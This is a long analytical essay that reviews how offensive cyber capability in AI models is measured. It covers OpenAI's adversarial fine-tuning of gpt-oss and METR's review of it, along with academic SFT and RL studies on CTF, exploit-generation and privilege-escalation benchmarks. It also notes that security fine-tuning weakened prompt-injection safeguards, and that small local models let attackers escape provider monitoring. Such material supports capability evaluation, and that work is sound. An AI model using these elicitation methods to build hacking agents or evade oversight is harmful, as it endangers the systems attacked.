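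It is still possible to estimate the smallest gain the test could have detected. Suppose that each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, and that training has no real effect, so any result that changes is equally likely to change in either direction. If six results change, the probability that all six change in the same direction is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. For five, it is about 6%, which is above the usual cutoff of 5%. So the trained model would have to solve at least six new challenges, and still solve all the old ones, for the gain to be statistically significant. If it failed two that it had solved before training, it would have to solve ten new ones.

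| Professional challenges in the test | Smallest clear gain if the model loses none | Smallest clear gain if it loses two |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 points | 27 points |
| 50 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 8 points |

If the set had about 50 challenges, training could have added ten points without producing a clear result. A ten-point gain would also have put gpt-oss ahead of o3 on this test. The table is only a rough guide, because OpenAI made several attempts at each challenge, and a comparison using all of them could detect somewhat smaller changes on those particular challenges.

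OpenAI's published intervals are probably too narrow for this purpose. Wallace and colleagues call them 95% intervals, but they run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which makes them 90% intervals. Wallace and colleagues also calculated them by resampling the attempts at each challenge while keeping the challenges the same. The intervals therefore reflect how much the score might change if the model tried the same challenges again, but not how much it might change on different challenges, which an attacker will face.

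The choice of metric matters at least as much. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. The pass@k formula converts the number of successes into a challenge's score as follows.

| Successes in 16 attempts | pass@1 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% |

One lucky success therefore takes a challenge from 0% to 75%. In a set of 50 challenges, this would raise the average by 1.5 points, so two lucky successes would close the 3-point gap between gpt-oss and o3.

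Pass@12 hides gains in reliability. If training raised a model's successes on a challenge from two in 16 attempts to all 16, its pass@12 on that challenge would rise by only 5 percentage points. RL often improves reliability in this way, so pass@12 is a poor measure of what the training did, even if it is suitable for modeling an attacker who can retry in private.

So the study is good evidence that this training didn't produce a large jump in the number of hard challenges gpt-oss can solve. It is weak evidence against a gain of five or ten points, and even weaker evidence against a gain in reliability.

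### Other ways to raise the score

Wallace and colleagues also tried three methods besides RL. One was SFT, in which they trained gpt-oss on successful solutions to high-school and uncategorised challenges from an internal model that preceded o3. Solutions in another model's style can be awkward to learn from, so they also tried having gpt-oss reword them before training. Neither version helped, perhaps because the solutions came from the easier challenges and gpt-oss already did well on the high-school ones. By contrast, SFT had added 38 points to the much smaller model that Normann and colleagues trained.

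The second method changed the harness so that at each step gpt-oss proposed several possible next commands and picked the one it judged best. This helped only slightly, perhaps because a model that can't find the right approach also can't recognise it.

The third was to let the model try each challenge more often. Wallace and colleagues say that none of the three methods added more than four points. For retries this can hardly be true without some limit on their number, because the same paper estimates that with 367 attempts per challenge the model would solve 75% of the professional set. The estimate comes from fitting a curve:

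pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how much each further attempt helps. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is lower, they tend to fail in the same ways and returns diminish.

The estimate is very sensitive to α. Suppose, for illustration, that the model's pass@12 is 40%. It would need about 650 attempts to reach 75% if α is 0.25, about 335 if α is 0.30, and about 210 if α is 0.35. The estimate also assumes that the model could eventually solve every challenge, because the curve rises towards 100% as the number of attempts grows. If the model could never solve 30% of the challenges, no number of attempts would get it to 75%. Wallace and colleagues themselves call the estimate naive, and it can't be much more precise than "hundreds of attempts".

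(A figure caption in the paper ties the "hundreds" to a score of 50%, not 75%. On the same curve, a score of 50% would take at most 184 attempts as long as α is no higher than 1, so 367 belongs with the 75%.)

Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced group could make hundreds of attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on its own machines, but that needing so many would deter someone who has to stay unnoticed on a live system. An attacker with a seven-figure budget could certainly pay for hundreds of attempts on a few valuable targets, so the low score at twelve attempts offers little reassurance about that kind of attacker.

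### Why the training did so little

The researchers give several reasons for the small gain. MFT had improved the biology scores mainly through web browsing and fewer refusals, and neither helped much on the cyber tests. The original model never refused, and the trained model didn't try browsing 74% of the time and found something helpful only 4% of the time.

The first point is solid, but the second partly reflects how the test was set up. Sites that host solutions to old challenges often also explain general hacking techniques, and OpenAI blocked those sites entirely. Real attackers can use the whole web, but they also face targets with no published solution. Browsing may therefore help them more than the 4% figure suggests, but less than it would help on old challenges without the blocks.

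The other part of the explanation is that most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long its tools would run before they timed out, wasted time on slow commands, gave up and guessed the flag, or abandoned a promising approach too early. It sometimes had trouble with the format of its tools, and on the ranges it made too little use of the hints. OpenAI had given gpt-oss extensive RL on general agent skills before this study, so Wallace and colleagues aren't surprised that some extra training on security added little.

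This is plausible, but it is an odd explanation for a limit on what the model could do. Poor time management and giving up too soon are habits, and practice on long tasks with a clear reward is an obvious way to correct them. If they persisted after both the original training and MFT, gpt-oss may be unable to do better, or the 264 challenges may have been too few or of the wrong difficulty. The high-school challenges, for instance, may have been too easy to give RL any signal.

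The model's scores on the training challenges would help to choose between these explanations. If it had become much better at those challenges but not at new ones, the likely problem was too little variety in the data. If it hadn't improved even on those, the training itself hadn't worked. OpenAI left the trained model's scores on the high-school and collegiate sets out of its results because the model had trained on them, which is right for estimating its ability but makes the training harder to judge.

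A programmer could also fix some of these failures. A harness can show the model how much time a command has left, or repair a badly formatted request. If these failures held gpt-oss back, a month of work on the harness might have achieved more than the training did, and an attacker could do both.

The result also may not apply to other models, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with RL on agent tasks. Academic groups that started from less capable models have reported much larger gains from training. For a heavily trained model, MFT may mostly be a check that no large capability has been missed, but it could reveal much more capability in a model that has had less RL.

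### What OpenAI left untested

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may have underestimated how well gpt-oss could hack. Their data set was small and uneven. It was strong on cryptography puzzles but had no examples of real zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. So they didn't train the model to find such flaws, even though finding them is among the most valuable things a hacking model could do.

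They also used simple harnesses. Other researchers have had better results with systems in which one agent plans and assigns work to others, and specialised security software might help too. The model card describes the scores as likely lower bounds.

In biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It lacked the capacity to put them through MFT, so it underestimated how capable an attacker could make them. The error is on the side of caution, since it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

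In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison, so OpenAI's case for release rested on gpt-oss being too weak in absolute terms and on o3, a stronger model, also being below High. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on comparisons alone, because if every developer shows only that its new model is slightly better than the last one, a series of releases that each look harmless can end at a dangerous level.

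The paper's abstract has become a little more reserved about the study's purpose. In an earlier version, Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they say instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from the release "is limited".

### METR's review of the method

Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on the method: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has studied hacking agents; and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and early results from a rehearsal of MFT on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. They could also question the researchers in a one-hour session.

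METR reports that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to approve what it published. It says this changed none of its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the paper had changed between drafts. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker, such as a start-up that heavily retrains the model and then publishes the result for others to build on.

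Within these limits METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as high-urgency. By its own count, OpenAI implemented eight.

| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented | High-urgency | High-urgency and implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
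| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

METR also writes that the model card shows nine of its 17 recommendations as adopted, which doesn't match its table. The card's nine seems to be the number of high-urgency recommendations, from all reviewers, that OpenAI acted on. According to the card, the reviewers together made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as high-urgency. The numbers still don't quite fit, because if METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made only five, yet six of the 12 high-urgency ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged or relabelled some recommendations.

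Most of the urgent advice concerned biology, where gpt-oss was closest to the threshold. Two of METR's six items dealt only with the training data and test for finding errors in laboratory protocols. In three others that also applied to hacking, METR asked OpenAI to state how much computing power, skill and data it assumed attackers with few resources would have, to separate refusals from real failures, and to show how scores grow with more computing power when the model is used. METR considers all three done.

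OpenAI did not fully adopt one recommendation that was more relevant to the cyber result. A reviewer had asked OpenAI to use better harnesses and select the best of several attempts in every evaluation. OpenAI had tried this selection in some of the cyber tests and expected little gain from rerunning everything. But many of gpt-oss's failures came from poor use of tools and time, so improving the harness was probably the most promising step left.

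METR remained dissatisfied on one urgent point, the criteria for calling a model High, which OpenAI has not published. OpenAI described the decision as a "holistic process" that weighs test scores, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, registered in advance, but didn't say what they are, how it chose them or how the registration works. The paper gives only rough guidance for cybersecurity. Doing well on the ranges would not prove that a model is High, but doing badly strongly suggests that it lacks skills it would need to attack on its own. The trained gpt-oss scored slightly below o3 on hard CTFs and failed every range unaided. Without the criteria, outsiders can't tell how much more it would have had to improve for OpenAI to decide against the release.

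## Experiments that train on recorded solutions

SFT did not help gpt-oss, but academic groups have reported clear gains from it with smaller models. Their main difficulty is finding something for the model to imitate. CTF organisers usually shut down the vulnerable machines after the competition, leaving mostly write-ups in which players explain how they solved a challenge. Unlike trajectories, write-ups don't record every command and its output. InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench don't include training tasks either. Small models can't easily record solutions of their own because they rarely succeed.

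### Two ways to get recordings

In *Cyber-Zero*, published in August 2025, researchers from Amazon and Monash University generated recordings by having one copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, play the competitor and another play the computer. The second copy had a write-up of the challenge, so it could invent plausible output for each command and give a hint when the competitor got stuck. The researchers kept the conversations that ended with the right flag, which gave them 9,464 training trajectories from 6,188 write-ups. None of the commands ran on a real machine, so some would probably fail on one.

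The same five researchers took the opposite approach in a second paper that month, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They rebuilt 658 old challenges in containers, which are isolated environments that a computer can start and discard quickly. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted the challenges, sometimes with a write-up as a hint, and together solved 274. The researchers limited the number of solutions per challenge, which left 486 trajectories, all from runs that captured a real flag.

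Those 486 trajectories are heavily skewed towards skills the two models already had. The models solved 141 of the 228 cryptography challenges but only 20 of the 163 in binary exploitation (taking control of a program through low-level flaws such as buffer overflows). Binary exploitation is closer to what a real intruder needs than solving cryptography puzzles. Collecting successful attempts yields the least training data where models are weakest, much as RLVR gives no signal on tasks that a model always fails.

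### What the scores show

Both papers fine-tuned the 8, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions (8B, 14B and 32B) of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. They tested the models in a harness called EnIGMA+, which allowed 40 turns per attempt. The researchers dropped 17 tasks that they couldn't set up, which left 323. The table gives pass@1 in percent, before and after training, with four prompted models for comparison. The last column is the share of all 323 tasks solved, so it depends most on NYU CTF, which has 192 of them.

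| Model | Training trajectories | InterCode CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 9,464 simulated | 41.8 → 64.8 | 1.6 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 23.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 486 verified | 41.8 → 53.8 | 1.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 10.0 | 13.3 → 18.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 9,464 simulated | 60.4 → 73.6 | 2.6 → 9.9 | 12.5 → 20.0 | 20.1 → 29.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 486 verified | 60.4 → 71.4 | 2.6 → 5.7 | 12.5 → 17.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 |
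| Qwen3 32B | 9,464 simulated | 65.9 → 82.4 | 4.7 → 13.5 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 486 verified | 65.9 → 83.5 | 4.7 → 10.4 | 5.0 → 17.5 | 22.0 → 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 81.3 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 |

*Cyber-Zero* reports gains of "up to 11.4%", and Zhuo and colleagues report gains of up to 9.9%. Both figures are percentage points over all the tasks, and both come from the 32B model. The 11.4-point gain is fairly typical of *Cyber-Zero*'s simulated trajectories, which also improved five models from outside the Qwen3 family and produced a median gain of about 10 points across all eight models. The 9.9-point gain is less typical of Zhuo and colleagues' verified trajectories, which added only 5.6 points at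 each of the two smaller sizes.

Training on the simulated trajectories raised the 32B model from 71 solved tasks to 108, a gain far too large to be luck. The Cybench results are much less certain. A rise from 5.0% to 17.5% there means seven solved tasks instead of two. By the test applied to gpt-oss above, a model that still solves every task it solved before needs six new solutions for a statistically significant gain, so none of the Cybench gains in the table is significant by itself.

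It is unclear whether larger models gain more. The simulated trajectories added 9.9, 9.0 and 11.4 points as Qwen3 model size increased, and 6.0, 10.8 and 4.6 points for the older Qwen2.5 at similar sizes, with no clear pattern. The verified trajectories helped the largest model most, but three data points are too few to establish a trend, let alone one that an evaluator could extend to a frontier model.

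The effect of more data is clearer. The 14B model scored 58.2% on InterCode CTF after training on a tenth of the simulated challenges, slightly worse than with no training, and 73.6% after training on all of them. Its score on NYU CTF also rose, from 5.7% with one recording per challenge to 9.9% with three. Training it on a hundred verified trajectories did not improve it. An evaluator who trains on a small set and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about the most the model could do.

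Zhuo and colleagues describe the 32B model's improvement as nearly linear up to 486 trajectories. That trend can't continue for long, since at that rate the model would pass 100% at about 3,800 trajectories. Training on 9,464 simulated trajectories raised its score only 1.5 points more than training on the 486 verified ones. Either each verified trajectory helps much more than a simulated one, or the benefit of adding more falls quickly after the first few hundred. The two data sets differ in too many ways to tell which.

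### Learning security or learning the harness

The training trajectories use the same command format as the tests, so a model could improve just by learning to operate the harness. The best evidence for this comes from SWE-agent-LM, a pair of models that other researchers had trained to repair software. The 7B version solved none of the 323 tasks because it failed to follow basic instructions. After training on the simulated trajectories, it solved 16.7%. Qwen2.5 7B, a closely related model without the software training, rose from 10.8% to 16.8%. Since the two final scores are almost the same, around 11 of SWE-agent-LM's 16.7 points probably only restored abilities that Qwen2.5 7B already had.

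*Cyber-Zero* takes the low starting scores as evidence that software-engineering skill doesn't carry over to security. The 7B model's score doesn't support this conclusion, because a model that can't follow the instructions will fail whether or not it knows any security.

The results from the simulated trajectories suggest the same thing. They produced larger overall gains than the verified ones at every size, although a language model had made up all the computer output. The comparison isn't fair, because there were 19 times as many simulated trajectories, but made-up output would have done more harm if the model were mainly learning technical facts. It may have learned more about how to proceed, such as exploring first, reading long output in pieces and changing course when stuck. According to *Cyber-Zero*, the trained agents got stuck less and coped better with noisy output.

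Those habits would help an attacker, so a worst-case estimate should include them, but some may be useful only in EnIGMA+. Testing the models in a harness that wasn't used in training would show how much of the gain remains.

### How much came from the teacher

A teacher is a model that produces recordings for another model to imitate. DeepSeek-V3, the teacher for the simulated trajectories, scored 30.3% in the same harness, 8.3 points above the untrained 32B model. The 32B model gained 11.4 points from training, so most of its gain was catching up with the teacher, and it finished only 3.1 points ahead. The smaller trained models stayed below the teacher.

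DeepSeek-V3 was already free to download, so an attacker could have reached 30.3% without training anything. Training mostly made that score cheaper to reach. DeepSeek-V3 has about 21 times as many parameters as the student and, judging by the costs listed in *Cyber-Zero*, cost about nine times as much per solved task as the untrained 32B model. An attacker who can retry in private could spend the savings on more attempts.

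The 32B student could overtake its teacher partly because it saw only the teacher's successes. The recordings also contained human knowledge from the write-ups. On the practice challenges in CTF-Dojo, hints from write-ups raised the average success rate of six models from about 26% to 33%, even though only 150 of the 658 challenges had a matching write-up. Zhuo and colleagues then removed the hints from the recordings, so the solver seemed to have thought of the right idea unaided. On NYU CTF, the student trained on simulated trajectories more than doubled its teacher's score, but on Cybench it scored 10 points lower than its teacher.

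Training on a stronger model's solutions helped somewhat. DeepSeek-V3 scored almost six points higher than Qwen3-Coder, which scored 24.5%. The 32B model reached 31.3% when trained on DeepSeek-V3's solutions, about two points more than the 29.4% it reached when trained on Qwen3-Coder's. Training on both sets of solutions brought it to 31.9%.

Zhuo and colleagues didn't use models from OpenAI or Anthropic as teachers because of restrictions on training with their output. Criminals would ignore those restrictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 36.2% of the practice challenges without hints, against 30.4% for DeepSeek-V3, so it could have supplied recorded solutions to harder challenges. These experiments therefore probably understate what an attacker could achieve with small models. The strongest model in existence has no better teacher, so an evaluator would have to train it on human recordings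 or its own successes.

### Overlap with the tests

Published write-ups could also give away the answers to test tasks. For the simulated trajectories, the researchers excluded every write-up from any competition that the benchmarks draw on, a strict rule that also removes other challenges by the same organisers. For CTF-Dojo, they removed individual test challenges, three of them by hand. They also stripped flags from the write-ups and checked a fifth of the trajectories for leftover hints.

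These precautions make direct copying an unlikely explanation for the gains. But NYU CTF covers competitions from 2017 to 2023, so Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3, like gpt-oss, may have seen published solutions in their original training. That could inflate the scores, and also the gain if fine-tuning made partly remembered solutions easier to recall. Testing on challenges released after the base model's training would show whether the gain depends on such recall.

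Much of the remaining similarity is legitimate. CTF authors reuse types of flaw, so practice on one competition should help with the next. An attacker also benefits from such practice when a target has a familiar type of flaw, but less when the flaw is new.

### Whether the baseline was good enough

The untrained models received a standard prompt in a harness they hadn't practised with. Normann and colleagues raised a smaller Qwen3 model's score by 20 points just by improving the prompt, so a few days of work on the prompt might have closed part of the gap. The untrained 32B model also solved only two Cybench tasks, while the untrained 14B model solved five. This may be chance, or the larger model may have been poorly elicited.

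Retries, at least, did not make up the difference. On NYU CTF, two attempts per task took the untrained 14B model only to 3.0%, well below the 7.7% that the trained one reached with a single attempt. The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to five. (The table gives 9.9% instead of 7.7% because it uses a single attempt in which the model always chose its most likely next token. The gain is 7.3 points by that method and 5.7 by sampling, so even this choice matters.)

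Poor baselines can exaggerate the gains from training by much more than this. *CyberLLMInstruct* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models on 54,928 security questions and instructions with answers, then gave them a multiple-choice quiz. Phi 3 Mini rose from 5% to 54% on the 80-question version. Guessing would score far more than 5%, so the model before fine-tuning must have been failing to answer in a form the grader could read. For Llama 3 8B, the results table shows a rise from 38.75% to 82.5%, but the text gives a baseline of 81.25%. If the text is right, training added about one point instead of 44.

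### Exploits for known flaws

CTFs are puzzles, but many real attacks use flaws that are already public. In *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (June 2026) studied how well models write exploits for entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The model receives a description of a flaw and drafts a program that demonstrates it. The researchers, most of them at Cisco, had a stronger model rewrite published exploits to make them clearer and more complete, then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on the resulting examples, which covered more than 4,500 CVEs.

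GPT-5.2 graded each draft out of 26 against a published exploit. On 46 flaws that allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine, the average rose from 6.58 to 9.38. The gain is about 11% of the available marks, and Chen and colleagues report it as an improvement of over 42.5%. On 22 path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use, the average fell from 13.53 to 10.18.

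The study is weak evidence of a gain in hacking ability because nobody ran the exploits. A grader may prefer a neat program that doesn't work to an ugly one that does, and the model had trained on neat programs. About 40% of the improvement came from avoiding damage, preventing accidental misuse and documenting the code, which are of little use to an attacker. The score for targeting the right flaw in the right way rose only from 0.77 to 1.03 out of 5. Chen and colleagues say that running the exploits should be the main test in future work.

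Training improved the model on one type of attack but made it worse at path traversal. Chen and colleagues suggest that path traversal attacks follow simple patterns that a model can memorise, while remote code execution needs longer reasoning. An attacker could keep the model from before and after training and use whichever version suits the target. A worst-case estimate should likewise use the better version for each type of task, chosen by its score on separate development tasks.

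### Trained small models and prompted large ones

Both CTF papers describe their best model as comparable to leading systems. The table supports this for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the better 32B model solved 12 fewer tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is uncertain, because *Cyber-Zero* reports a score of 43.3% for that model, while Zhuo and colleagues report 39.0% in the same harness. On remote code execution, Chen and colleagues' trained model scored 9.38, compared with 16.96 for OpenAI's o3. Neither model was trained on the flaws used in the final test.

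The prompted CTF scores date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. Chen and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox and that Mythos Preview found thousands across other software. Today's best prompted models would almost certainly score far higher than the trained 32B model on all three benchmarks, although the findings Anthropic reported aren't scores on those benchmarks.

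The gains in these experiments may not carry over to the case that worries evaluators most, a model that already scores near the top. None of the models fine-tuned in the two CTF papers solved more than 24% of the tasks before training.

### What security training does to safety behaviour

ElZemity and colleagues also tested their seven models against hostile prompts before and after fine-tuning. The tests covered ten kinds of weakness, such as revealing private information or obeying malicious instructions hidden in the input (prompt injection). A score of 1 means fully secure and 0 means completely vulnerable. Every model got worse in every category. On prompt injection, the average score fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

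The training data included phishing messages and malicious code, so some loss of caution is unsurprising. ElZemity and colleagues can't say whether harmless security material would have had the same effect. Other language models wrote the attacks and judged the answers, mostly in single exchanges, and no test required a model to break into anything. The results therefore show that this training weakened safeguards, but not that it made the models better at hacking.

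Weaker safeguards also make skill harder to measure, because models can refuse requests for working exploits far more often than they refuse CTFs. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, o3 refused about 40% of exploit requests and GPT-5 refused more than 82%, though newer models refused less than 10% after small changes to the prompt. Evaluators therefore need the helpful-only baseline for such requests even when none of the training data is meant to remove refusals.

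## Experiments that train by trial and reward

Normann and colleagues at TU Wien followed supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so that their model could practise recovering from its own mistakes. The resulting model, PrivEsc-LLM 4B, is named after its task, privilege escalation, and its four billion parameters. Their study deserves the most weight in this section because they kept the test material out of the training and ran every test exercise ten times.

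Their twelve Linux exercises test privilege escalation, in which an intruder who is already on a machine tries to become root, its administrator. They cover common mistakes such as passwords left in files, overly broad permissions and badly written scheduled jobs. In each round, the model writes one response and the harness runs the commands in it. The main score is the share of runs that reach root within 20 rounds.

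### Keeping the test out of the training

Ten generators produced the practice machines. Each plants one family of weakness in a fresh machine and randomises details such as usernames, passwords and file locations. Normann and colleagues barred the generators from using the specific programs, passwords and paths that appear in the test, and they scanned every training recording for them. In one family, an ordinary program has a permission that lets any user run it with administrator rights. The model practised on 24 such programs, none of which appears in the test, so it had to recognise the same weakness in an unfamiliar program.

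The team also built a separate set of practice machines for choosing between versions of the model, so those choices couldn't inflate the test score.

Ten of the twelve test exercises belong to families that the model practised. The eleventh, in which the ordinary account may run any command as administrator without a password, has no direct counterpart in training, but the model solved it every time even before training. The twelfth comes from a family that the researchers deliberately left out of training. That exercise involves an account with permission to control Docker, software that runs programs in containers.

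### What each stage added

| Model | Runs reaching root within 20 rounds | Estimated cost per 1,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, untrained | 40.8% | $4.14 |
| Qwen3 4B after SFT | 79.2% | $2.69 |
| Qwen3 4B after SFT and RL (PrivEsc-LLM) | 93.3% | $2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | $28.50 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | about $12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (the teacher) | 99.2% | $4.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | $175.90 |

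SFT produced most of the improvement and cost much less than RL. It added 46 successes in 120 runs for about $15 of computing, while RL added 17 more for about $106. An evaluator starting from nothing would pay considerably more, because these figures cover only the final training runs and exclude the recordings, the discarded versions and the tests.

The result of SFT depended heavily on how the recordings were prepared. The researchers compared six methods, using the same number of recordings and the same training for each, and scores on the practice machines ranged from 51% to 73%. An evaluator who tried only the worst method would have underestimated the model by 22 points.

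Too much RL could also make the model worse on machines it hadn't trained on. With each of the four reward schemes the team tried, the score on the separate practice machines peaked at 87% to 90% and then fell, although the model kept doing well on the machines it was training on. The largest drop, from 90% to 75%, came when the reward included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. That model often tried a familiar attack before seeing any sign that it would work. An evaluator who tests only the final version of a model could therefore miss its best performance.

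The measured gain also depends on the prompt, because the untrained model's score varies widely with it. The trained model scored between 88% and 92% with three prompts, but training added about 48 points with the untrained model's best prompt and about 67 with its worst.

### Comparing the small model with larger ones

Within five rounds, the small model PrivEsc-LLM reached root in 78.3% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 66.7%. The difference of 14 runs in 120 is only just significant, even if every run counts as independent. It also reflects speed more than ability, because Claude solved all 120 runs within 20 rounds. Unlike Claude, PrivEsc-LLM had trained on this type of task with a reward that favoured quick solutions. Speed matters to an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, but neither the exercises nor the reward involved avoiding detection.

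The 20-round limit also affects the ranking. With 60 rounds, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 52.5% to 92.5%, almost matching the trained model, which gained only one more success.

Claude cost about 83 times as much per success as PrivEsc-LLM, so the $121 spent on training PrivEsc-LLM would pay for itself after about 700 successes if it replaced Claude. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher model, scored higher than PrivEsc-LLM and cost only about twice as much per success, so the training would take roughly 47,000 successes to pay for itself if PrivEsc-LLM replaced DeepSeek.

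As in the CTF experiments, attackers could already download the teacher. But the teacher's weights take up about 160 gigabytes and the student's take up about 8, so the student fits on one consumer graphics card. An attacker could run it without sending anything to a company that might notice the misuse. A worst-case estimate that records only the best score would leave this out.

### Where the remaining failures fell

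The 93.3% is an average of two very different results. The eight failures in 120 runs all came from the Docker exercise.

| Test exercise | Successes after SFT | Successes after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weak administrator password | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Flaw in a scheduled backup job | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Docker access (family left out of training) | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The other nine exercises | 86 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
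| Total | 95 of 120 | 112 of 120 |

The trained model therefore succeeded in every attempt outside the withheld family but in only a fifth of its attempts on exercises from that family. If half of the twelve exercises had come from withheld families and the model had succeeded at the same low rate on all of them, its overall score would have been 60%. The overall score depends on how closely the test exercises resemble the training exercises, even though the two sets share no passwords or file names.

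The Docker score of 2 successes in 10 has a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 51%, and the rise from 0 after SFT could easily be chance. The score also comes from one exercise in one family, so more runs of it would provide little evidence about how the model would handle other unfamiliar weaknesses.

In each failed run, the model noticed that it had access to Docker and usually became administrator inside a container, but it didn't gain the same control of the machine itself. It then repeated the same steps until it ran out of rounds. Gemma 4 31B solved the exercise ten times out of ten without this training. Normann and colleagues suggest that the small model knows too little about Docker, and that RL mostly amplifies behaviour a model already has.

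The researchers left Docker out of the training to see whether skill would carry over, so this result shows a limit on generalisation rather than on what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who wanted a model that could exploit Docker would include it in the training. The limit matters more for attackers who hope to find unknown kinds of weakness, because they can't build practice machines for those.

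The test also contains only machines that the agent can break into. Normann and colleagues did not measure whether the model would recognise a secure machine and stop, or report a weakness that isn't there.

### Practising on generated cryptography puzzles

Normann and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply RLVR to an interactive security task. Two groups had done something similar in 2025, with smaller tests and weaker controls.

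Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, built Random-Crypto, a generator that produces 50 types of puzzle, each with a hidden flag. Because it randomizes the parameters, the supply of puzzles is practically endless. They used GRPO, without an SFT stage, to train Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, which could run Python code while solving the puzzles. They trained only on easy puzzles because the model solved harder ones so rarely that it learned only to collect the small rewards for formatting its output correctly.

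After training, the model had a pass@8 of 88% on easy test puzzles. The reported improvement of 78 points implies a baseline of 10%, but the paper's introduction gives 35%. The 10% is the untrained model's score on all 50 test puzzles, only about a third of which are easy. If the five puzzles it solved were all easy, it solved about 30% of the easy ones, which is close to 35%. The real gain is therefore probably nearer 53 points than 78. It is also misleading to compare the trained model's 88% on easy puzzles with the 34% that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored on the full set.

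Even the 53-point gain came partly from the model learning to use the harness. Before training, the model often wrote a working program and then made up an answer without waiting for the program to run. Its use of the correct answer format rose from about 40% to nearly 80% early in training. Its success rate per attempt improved more slowly, from about 10% to 30%. The trained model was still unreliable, succeeding in most of its eight attempts on only 24% of the easy puzzles.

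Muzsai and colleagues also tried giving hints, either throughout training or only at the beginning. On easy puzzles without hints, these two versions had about the same pass@8 as one trained without hints. The three differed much more on tests they hadn't trained for. On 120 tasks from PicoCTF, the school-level competition, both versions trained with hints rose by 11 percentage points to 18%, while the one trained without hints gained one point. All but 25 of these tasks come with files that the agent couldn't handle well, so 18% may be close to the most it could have scored.

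On a multiple-choice test of cryptography, only the version with hints at the beginning improved, from about 4% to 19% at pass@8. Each question has four to eight options, so if only one is right, eight random guesses would include it at least 65% of the time. The 4% score therefore suggests that the model mostly failed to give a usable answer, and the rise to 19% is weak evidence that it learned any cryptography.

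### Two kinds of reinforcement learning

In *Pentest-R1*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in two stages, both using GRPO. In the first stage, the model read part of a written account of how an expert broke into a practice machine, and it earned a reward when its next command resembled the expert's. Nothing ran on a real machine, so this stage is closer to imitation than to trial and error. In the second stage, the model attempted InterCode CTF tasks and earned a large reward for finding the flag, with small rewards and penalties along the way.

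The tests were Cybench and AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks. The table gives the number of tasks each version solved at least once in three attempts.

| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| SFT on the expert accounts | 1 | 3 |
| First RL stage only | 3 | 5 |
| Second RL stage only | 3 | 4 |
| Both RL stages | 8 | 6 |

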